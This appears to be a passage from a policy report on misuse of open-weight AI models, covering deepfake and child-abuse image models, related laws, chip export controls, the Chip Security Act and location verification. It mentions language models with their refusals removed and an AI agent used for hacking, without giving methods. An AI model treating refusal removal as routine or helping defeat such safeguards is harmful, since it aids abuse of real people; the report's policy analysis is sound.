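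In biology, making safeguards harder to undo can be worthwhile even if some attackers could still undo them. Guerra told RAND that getting information from a model is one small step toward an attack. The attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra doubts that developers will ever achieve full tamper resistance, and recommends adding obstacles at every stage, including checks on synthetic DNA orders and systems to detect misuse early.

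The protection also depends on other developers, because an attacker who finds that one model lacks biology knowledge can switch to one that has it. By the same reasoning that made gpt-oss look safe to release, filtering a new model prevents misuse only to the extent that the model is more capable than the unfiltered ones people have already downloaded.

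## Image models altered on home computers to make deepfakes

The harm from modifying models at home is best documented for image models, which people have altered this way since 2022. Many of the altered models make pictures of real women without their consent, often sexual ones, and some make pictures of child sexual abuse.

### Stable Diffusion and likeness adapters

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that draws what the user describes, in August 2022. During training, the developer adds noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by the description.

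The first version of Stable Diffusion had only about a billion weights, or 2 GB at 16 bits. Stability AI said it would run on a gaming card with less than 10 GB of VRAM, which many gamers already owned. The release included a filter for sexual pictures, but it was a separate program that users could switch off.

Users soon began to train the model on new subjects and share the results. Most now do this with LoRA adapters, which can hold a drawing style, a cartoon character or the look of a product. A likeness adapter holds one person's appearance, so anyone with the file can put that person in any scene. Such pictures are called deepfakes.

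The same technique has many ordinary uses. An illustrator can keep a character's face the same from page to page, and an actor can agree to appear in generated scenes. People also use text-to-image models in advertising, animation, education and urban design.

### The Oxford study

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the deepfake models that anyone could download from Hugging Face and Civitai, a website that specializes in image models. The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, first collected the public details of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They checked how people used the tag and found that these models were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person.

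By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Four-fifths of the models were tagged as LoRA adapters.

The researchers then examined a smaller group of 15,349 altered versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. They read each model's name and description and labeled it by hand.

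| Base model and website | Altered models examined | Deepfake models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44 percent of new Flux adapters on the site were for deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux's release caused much of the increase, because Flux produced better images than earlier open models and was easier to customize. The timing fits, but other things may have changed that month too.

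About 96 percent of the deepfake models in this group depicted women. Of the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a group of people. Most of the subjects worked in film, television or music, but those hundred models accounted for less than a tenth of all downloads. More than a thousand other models had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers found no sign that anyone in the smaller group had consented.

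A fairly small number of people made these models. Civitai had 2,804 uploaders of "Celebrity" models. Half of them had shared only one model, and one user had uploaded 975. Tips from other users totaled about $1,500, so few uploaders can have done it for tips. Most users only had to download the models, as with language models that someone else has altered.

Altering an image model to make deepfakes takes little data. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, and a video tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a card with 24 GB of VRAM. The researchers didn't test these figures. Few gamers own a card with that much memory, although people can rent one for an hour. The photographs are easier to get, since almost anyone who uses social media has posted 20.

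### What the study could not count

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, so they counted tools rather than deepfakes. Someone who downloads a model may make thousands of pictures or none. The study also left out models that people keep to themselves or share in private groups, and these models probably include the worst ones.

It is also unclear how many of the models were for sexual pictures. About 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw", a common label for explicit material. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid the more explicit tags. But some users surely wanted a celebrity's face for a joke or a film poster.

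Most altered image models, including about 84 percent of the hand-labeled group, are neither deepfake models nor openly sexual ones. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the researchers judged sexual purpose by the model's name alone. Even so, a ban on sharing adapters would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong.

### Child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them taken down. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). *Harm without limits* (2026), also from IWF, reports that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third.

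The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

These figures count what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked. They do not measure how many images exist or how many children appear in them. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators produce large sets of images of the same child.

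Generated pictures can still hurt real people. Offenders have trained adapters on photographs of a woman the IWF calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight by a man she trusted. She is now in her twenties, and strangers can still make new pictures of her as a child. Analysts can sometimes tell that an image is artificial only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. Realistic fakes also make it harder for police to find children who are being abused now.

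IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for people who make this material, and has good evidence from their forums. Members advise one another against cloud services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, because the provider might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries such services. In December 2025, IWF examined a forum that offered 202 altered models, some trained on known victims or child actors. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

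The IWF's totals, however, combine images from every kind of generator. An image file sometimes records which model and adapter made it, but the user can delete that information, so nobody can calculate what share of the 6,310 images came from home computers.

People who are less careful about anonymity use hosted services. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* reports that in early 2026 Grok "undressed" people, including children, in thousands of pictures. After an international outcry, xAI announced that it would block such edits of real people where they are illegal. A company can quickly block edits on a service it hosts, though this helps only if the company does it. Nobody can add such a block to the copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

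Hosted services matter especially in schools. In a Spanish case that IWF describes, 20 girls came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Eleven boys had made or circulated the pictures. British children sent IWF and the helpline Childline 420 reports of faked sexual pictures of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) says some of these may involve ordinary photo editing. Local models probably produce most of the images that committed offenders make and a much smaller share of those that teenagers make, although a nudify service may itself run an altered open model.

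### Model-sharing sites and payment companies

At the time of the Oxford study, Hugging Face's rules prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people it depicted, but the site hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models, apparently because it mostly waited for complaints before acting. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its site but allowed models that could make them, as long as the samples shown with the models were not sexual.

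Civitai enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children much more strictly. It had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic pictures of minors. A site can evidently keep out most of what it actively looks for, but people can go elsewhere, such as to the forum with 202 models.

In May 2025, Civitai announced it would remove all models of identifiable people. Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) welcomed the decision, which covered all the roughly 35,000 models in the study. Civitai told its users that payment companies required the change, and it lost its card processor that month. The threat to the site's income seems to have mattered more than the researchers' findings.

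The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had already moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number in the study. The ban probably still reduced casual use, since a person browsing Civitai would no longer come across a celebrity's likeness by accident. But it did not undo the 15 million earlier downloads, and payment companies cannot pressure people who share files for free.

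### Laws on the pictures and on the models

Most early laws on deepfakes dealt with sharing a picture. Newer ones also cover making it, or altering a model for the purpose.

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (United States) | publishing intimate pictures without consent; removal by websites | crime since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (United Kingdom) | creating or requesting an intimate deepfake of an adult | in force since February 6, 2026 |
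| Crime and Policing Act (United Kingdom) | making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for child abuse images | passed in April 2026; this offence was not in force on August 25 |
| Revised child sexual abuse directive (European Union) | designing, adapting, acquiring, possessing or distributing such a tool | provisional agreement in June 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate photograph or deepfake of someone without their consent. Websites that host users' content must remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This can limit how far the picture spreads, which is often what the victim most needs. But the Act doesn't cover the altered model or pictures that the model's owner never publishes. The removal requirement is also too recent to have produced much evidence of its effect.

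Britain has gone further by making it a crime even to create the picture. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought that offence into force three weeks after the government signed them, during the controversy over Grok. The offence applies to someone working alone at home, but the police are unlikely to find out unless the person shares the picture or officers search the computer for another reason.

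Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", a tool for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition covers programs, electronic information and services, so it includes an adapter file. British law already prohibited the images, but the altered models were legal, according to the government's factsheet. Under the new offence, police who find such a model on a computer could bring charges even if its owner had deleted every picture.

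The Act protects a website that did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once it found out. It also has defenses for crime prevention and for people who received the file without asking for it. The factsheet adds that the offence will not criminalize AI developers, because it is aimed at people who optimize a model for abuse images. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, expects this distinction to become unclear, since many models can make both lawful and unlawful pictures. A model trained on photographs of known victims is easy to classify, but it is much harder to classify one that someone altered to draw any kind of pornography and that will also draw children.

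Parliament has passed the ban on these tools, but the official text still listed it as not in force in late August 2026. Several news reports that year described it as already in effect. Most of the Act begins only on dates that ministers choose. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police, explains that a first group of provisions took effect on June 29. The offence on child abuse tools was not among them, so it cannot explain any change in IWF's figures for the first half of the year.

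In 2024, a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that involved AI-made abuse images of real children. It is unclear whether such sentences deter others.

American law is more limited because the Constitution protects speech. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. The IWF reports that a federal district court recently found that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-made material, but not its production. No federal law specifically bans the altered models.

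### How far this record applies to language models

Some of this history would probably repeat with language models, because none of it depended on the models making pictures. A few thousand people altered image models, and many more downloaded the results. When one website banned the models, users moved some of them to another. Language models with their refusals removed already spread in the same way.

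Causing harm with a language model often takes more work than making a deepfake. The number of harmful acts depends roughly on how many people have the model, what share of them want to do harm, and what share of those can carry out the remaining steps. Many people want to make deepfakes, and there is almost nothing left to do once the picture exists. Very few people want to make a biological weapon, and those who do would still have most of the work to do after getting a model's answers. Millions of downloads could therefore lead to many deepfakes and no biological attacks. But a single attack could kill large numbers of people, so even a low rate of misuse could be dangerous.

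Making a deepfake also requires less new data than teaching biology to the filtered Deep Ignorance models. An image model can already generate faces and bodies, so 20 photographs are enough to add a particular person's face. The Deep Ignorance models would need a large and expensive collection of specialist text.

Some misuse of text is much closer to deepfakes. A threatening message harms the victim when they read it, and a romance scam takes patience rather than expertise. The IWF has found chatbots that invite users to act out the sexual abuse of a child. Hacking is in between, because an attacker needs a target but an AI agent can carry out many of the remaining steps, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

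Misuse of language models is also harder to detect than misuse of image models. A fake nude is itself evidence, and the person in it knows it is fake, but a scam letter from an altered model looks like any other scam letter. If investigators find few cases involving local language models, that may be only because they are hard to recognize.

Old image models have remained useful for years. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in late 2022, but the previous version, 1.5, stayed available. It still had more than 3 million downloads a month around the start of 2025, partly because it runs on cheap graphics cards and already had so many adapters. A four-year-old image model can still make a convincing fake of someone's face. An old language model may still write good scam letters too, but it should become less useful for hacking as defenders fix the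 flaws it can find.

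## Controls on gaming hardware: the mining limiter, export rules and the Chip Security Act

Nobody can recall an altered model once people have copied it, but running one requires a chip, and very few companies design chips that do it well. Hardware can therefore look easier to control. American export rules limit who abroad can buy certain chips, including the fastest gaming cards, but they don't limit what an owner does with a card at home. Limits on use are much rarer, and the best-known one was NVIDIA's attempt to slow cryptocurrency mining.

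### The mining limiter

In early 2021 gaming cards were hard to find at list price, partly because cryptocurrency miners were buying them. At the time, Ethereum paid miners whose computers helped maintain its record of transactions. To earn a payment, a computer had to guess the answer to a puzzle before other miners' computers did, and a gaming card could make tens of millions of guesses a second.

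When NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 in February 2021, it included a limiter that roughly halved the card's Ethereum mining speed. In May it began adding the limiter to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, though never to the 3090. It also began selling mining cards with no display outputs. NVIDIA said it wanted to leave the gaming cards for gamers. The company also had a commercial interest in separating the two markets, because miners tend to sell their old cards to gamers when mining becomes unprofitable, and those cards compete with new ones.

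NVIDIA's software looked for signs of Ethereum's particular mining calculation. The company never published the details, but the calculation has an unusual pattern. To test one guess, the card makes 64 reads of 128 bytes each, from scattered places in a table of more than 4 GB. That comes to 8,192 bytes per guess, and the speed of the card's memory sets the limit:

maximum guesses per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

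The RTX 3060's memory moves 360 GB a second, which allows at most about 44 million mining guesses a second. The limiter held the card to roughly half that rate. Few other programs read memory this way for hours, and games ran at their normal speed.

NVIDIA said users could not remove the limiter because the chip, its built-in software and the driver (the program that lets a computer use the card) checked one another. Miners partly defeated it within months and completely by May 2022. That September Ethereum stopped using mining, which left the limiter without a purpose. There is little sign that the limiter helped gamers much. Gaming cards stayed well above their list prices through the rest of 2021, then became cheaper in 2022 as mining profits fell.

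### Why AI is harder to recognize

Memory bandwidth limits both text generation and Ethereum mining. But every miner had to do exactly the same calculation, because the network rejected anything else, so a miner who altered it to escape the limiter would have earned nothing. People who run AI models can store the weights at a different precision, divide the work differently or switch to a model with another design, and still get a useful answer.

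A limiter that slowed every matrix multiplication would also slow games. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, but so does DLSS, the NVIDIA software that sharpens the picture in many games, and both run on the same part of the chip. A limiter might instead be able to detect large language models because they repeatedly read many gigabytes of weights, which games rarely do.

Even then, the limiter could not detect what a model was being used for. A copy of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed does the same multiplications in the same order as the original, with slightly different numbers. A limiter would therefore slow a lawyer summarizing confidential files as much as someone writing scam letters.

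NVIDIA also has less reason to want a limiter now. In 2021 it hoped to move miners to another product, while today it advertises AI as a feature of its gaming cards. It tries to keep these cards out of data centers, where it sells more expensive chips, but mainly by giving them less memory and through its driver software license, which has prohibited most data-center use since late 2017.

### Gaming cards under the 2023 export rule

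The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A revision in October 2023 also covered the fastest gaming card of the time. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes it as requiring permission to export certain consumer cards. The rule rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

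Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher because it works with shorter numbers. The RTX 4090 does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 330 trillion 16-bit ones, and either figure gives a TPP of about 5,280. NVIDIA advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations a second because it assumes half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, which the chip can skip. The rule does not count this shortcut, so the advertised speed has to be halved before calculating TPP.

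The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the 4090 was the only gaming card on sale that exceeded it. Below that threshold, a data-center chip still needs a license if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Gaming cards below 4,800 are exempt regardless of density.

The rule also gives gaming cards with a TPP above 4,800 an easier procedure than data-center chips. The exporter notifies the Commerce Department, which then has 25 days to object. NVIDIA nevertheless stopped officially selling the 4090 in China, and in December 2023 it introduced a slower version for that market, the RTX 4090D. It did the same with the next generation. The table lists each card's TPP, the features that matter most for running a language model and, in the last column, the maximum speed with the 17 GB file of Qwen3.8-27B.

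| Card | TPP | VRAM | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling, 17 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 2,280 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 55 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,280 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 59 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090D (2023, for China) | 4,710 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 59 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 (January 2025) | 6,700 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 105 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090D (January 2025, for China) | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 105 tokens/s |
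| RTX 5090D V2 (August 2025, for China) | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 79 tokens/s |

NVIDIA evidently designed the Chinese cards around the threshold, since both generations are less than 2 percent below it. The cards also depend on the gaming exemption. The 4090D's chip measures about 609 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 7.7, and a data-center chip with the same figures would need a license.

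### A limit on speed when memory matters more

The RTX 5090D has 29 percent less arithmetic speed than the 5090, but the same memory. Someone chatting with a local model would hardly notice the difference, and even training an adapter would take at most about 41 percent longer.

The RTX 5090D V2 was a larger loss for local AI. NVIDIA kept the TPP unchanged but cut memory and bandwidth by a quarter each. It did not explain the change, which may have been a response to a new licensing rule. Press reports in April 2025 said the Commerce Department had begun to require licenses for chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB a second or more, and the new card is just under that at 1,344 GB a second. The card can still run Qwen3.8-27B, but with less room for long conversations.

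TPP is a sensible measure for the rule's purpose, because the US government mainly wanted to slow the training of large models in China, and training depends heavily on arithmetic. It works badly as a limit on local use. The DGX Spark has a TPP of only about 2,000 but four times the memory of a 5090. A rule against large local models would have to limit memory instead, which would also restrict Apple's Macs and ordinary workstations that people buy for editing video.

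It is less clear how much these controls matter to large-scale AI. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that some gaming cards suit certain heavy computing jobs and could substitute for data-center chips. But the connections between gaming cards are slower, which is a serious handicap when thousands of chips train one model. Gaming cards do better at jobs that need only one or a few cards, such as answering users' questions.

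### Smuggled and refitted cards

Hardware news sites have reported since late 2023 that restricted gaming cards remain on sale in China and that workshops there rebuild them for AI servers. In a common conversion, they move the 4090's chip to a new circuit board with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount, and install a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit side by side. The rebuilt card's TPP stays at 5,280, but it can hold a model twice the size and has enough memory to train Qwen3.8-27B with ordinary LoRA instead of QLoRA.

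Public estimates of smuggling cover data-center chips rather than gaming cards. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a CNAS estimate that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety lobbying group, gives a figure of 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, far more than any gaming card costs.

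The trade in restricted chips has continued. In September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted NVIDIA chips to China through university purchases and companies in Southeast Asia. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to peel off labels and attach them elsewhere.

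### Working out where a chip is

Officials know from an export license where a chip is supposed to go, but they know much less about where it ends up. The Chip Security Act is meant to fix that. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the May 2025 House bill.

The method that gets the most attention is ping-based location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains it through an example from the researcher Erich Grunewald. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, which another chip can't imitate. The server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so

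maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

For each millisecond a server waits for a chip's reply, the chip can be at most 150 km away, because the signal must travel there and back no faster than light. Hainan, the part of China nearest to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 km from the city. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,800 km away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than light allows.

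A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may be abroad or may be in the right building with a slow connection. CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. That precision requires a nearby landmark server and very little network delay, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cover 50 miles and back in less than a thousandth of a second. Checking which country a chip is in is easier and is usually enough for export control.

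NVIDIA has built software of this kind. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* describes an optional service that estimates which country a chip is in from how long its signals take to reach NVIDIA's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Google's parent, Alphabet, was already using something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

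*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared several methods and found pings more robust than inventory software or inspections by video or mail, and cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. But it concluded that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. CSET expects the checks mainly to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It recommends following up those leads with in-person inspections and having an independent body run the servers, rather than the companies that sell the chips.

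### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 text

The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. The original version, in a copy published by the House Select Committee on China, would have required every covered chip to have location verification within 180 days. Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered alternatives, including on-site audits and a trusted American company's certification that it still controls its chips.

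The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer had been indicted on charges of diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Chip Security Act*, lists the vote as 42 to 0.

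Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and could choose from location checks, audits and attestations. Companies would have to report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when someone had tampered with it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

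In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, makes the good practical point that the audits are only "periodic" and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passes.

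In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a somewhat weaker version of the act to the annual defense bill. The committee's text had required Commerce to make companies report failed checks, but the amendment would only allow it to. The mechanisms would also have to follow the recommendations of a study that Commerce would complete within 210 days, and Commerce could waive the requirements if they hurt American companies too much.

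### Whether the act covers gaming cards

Reports have disagreed about whether the Chip Security Act covers gaming GPUs, partly because the text changed. The 2025 bill defined the covered chips by their export classification, chiefly 3A090, which contains the TPP thresholds. The RTX 4090 and 5090 exceed a TPP of 4,800, so on a plain reading the bill covered them. But according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill's supporters say they only ever meant data-center chips.

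Huizenga's June text is much clearer. It excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" from the definition of a covered chip. It directs Commerce to keep the definition limited to data-center products, and a separate provision says the act does not require tracking for anything else. It also exempts every chip inside the United States. The act therefore does not cover a home user's RTX 5090, whether in the United States or abroad. Another chip amendment to the defense bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), has the same exclusion.

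The exclusion depends on how a company sells a product, since gaming and data-center cards can share a chip design. NVIDIA's L40S, a data-center card, uses the same design as the RTX 4090. The RTX PRO 6000 could be harder to classify because it uses the RTX 5090's design with three times the memory, and NVIDIA sells it in both workstation and server versions.

The act would therefore do little to enforce the export rule on gaming cards. Selling an RTX 5090 to a buyer in China would remain restricted, but the government would have no new way to find out that one had arrived there.

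### Kill switches and geofencing

The Chip Security Act neither requires nor bans kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the act should be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that needs changes to the hardware. CAIS Action Fund overstates this provision when it writes that the act "explicitly forbids" both. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and a later law could require these mechanisms.

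### Supporters and opponents

Supporters argue that export controls achieve little if a restricted chip can reach China through a middleman in another country. FDD Action, a group that lobbies on national security, urged the committee in its *Action Alert* (2026) to approve the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. CNAS (2025) had recommended software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. CAIS Action Fund argues that reliable tracking would let Washington allow more sales to friendly countries, because without it the government has to restrict sales to whole regions where smuggling is common.

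The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November Foster said that NVIDIA representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They had put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

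The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. That makes it hard to call the technology infeasible, but "untested" is still partly fair. Running the software on a cooperative customer's machines is weaker evidence than testing it against smugglers who are trying to fool it, and nobody has run the system on millions of chips. The act allows for this by letting Commerce choose other methods, though audits have weaknesses too, as the dummy servers suggest.

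The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to the act on security grounds. It compares the act with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip a year later, and only one commercial phone ever used it. CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check reads no data and can't change how a chip runs. That difference is important as long as the mechanism does nothing more, but any software that many data centers must install still gives attackers another target.

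DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* reports the industry group ITI's argument that a government tracking mandate would make American technology look government-controlled and drive foreign customers toward alternatives, even though companies may have good reasons to track chips voluntarily. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, so this kind of suspicion exists even without the act. Friendly governments may react differently, particularly if accepting tracking gives them easier access to chips.

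NVIDIA also disputes how much smuggling matters, calling the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, in a statement reported by Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 140,000 chips in one year, although the estimate has a very wide range of uncertainty.

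### The December 2026 defense bill

The act's prospects improved in November, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is an NVIDIA customer, is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected chip smuggling. It says it complies with export law and will cooperate, according to Infobae. Foster said the episode had increased his colleagues' support for the act.

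On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote the next day. Two related bills went in with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of NVIDIA's more advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed little.

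Congress had not published the final text by then, so the exclusion of gaming cards could still change. It has not yet voted on the package either, though it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. If the final law keeps the one-year deadline, exporters would need some form of tracking or inventory control by about the end of 2027.

### Chips that enforce rules on use

Location verification can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that later mechanisms could let regulators remotely lock a misused chip or slow some of its functions. CSIS reports that an early version of the Chip Security Act would have had the government study such features.

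Foster proposed in 2025 that chips should not start without a valid export license. According to Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor and require each processor to check its license before going online. The bill would limit what an owner may do, and its effect on gaming cards would depend on how it defines "advanced".

Researchers at RAND described two such mechanisms in 2024. One would license a chip for a set amount of computation, after which the owner would need a new license. The other would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could join thousands of chips into a cluster to train a large model. The limit on connections would barely affect a single card in a home computer.

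These proposals target data centers because large training runs are much easier to recognize than small ones. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of expensive chips, concentrated in a few places, that use a lot of electricity and belong to companies governments can identify. Changing an existing model takes far less computing. Fine-tuning s1-32B took seven GPU-hours, or about 10¹⁹ operations at 400 trillion a second. Training Meta's Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³, about 70,000 times as many. A limit low enough to stop a run like s1-32B's would also stop much ordinary scientific computing and most business fine-tuning.

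A license check on home cards would also need the owner's cooperation in a way that a data-center check does not. A cloud company has contracts, auditors and a reputation to protect, while a private owner can disconnect a computer from the internet and keep running a local model.

New rules would take years to affect the hardware people already own. Manufacturers could build license checks into future gaming cards, but millions of existing cards have none. NVIDIA could try to add a restriction through a driver update, which gamers would eventually need to play new games. But someone who uses an RTX 3090 only to run language models could keep the old driver for as long as the card lasts.

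## Washington's 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Export controls on chips affect who can run large models, but a government can also try to control the weights. In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. By early December, they had placed no general limit on publishing, downloading or running open weights. The rules most likely to affect home users were those on foreign data centers and China's rules on exporting AI technology.

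### Two precedents

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the US government not to restrict open weights yet. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. NTIA assessed how much risk open weights added beyond the risk from closed models and older technology. OpenAI later took a similar approach with gpt-oss.

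The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further. It would have required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the computation used to train Llama 3 8B. The rule exempted open weights, along with any closed model less capable than the best open one. A company might therefore have needed a license to send its weights to a foreign data center, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

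### The June order against two closed models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. It bars mandatory federal licensing of model releases, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

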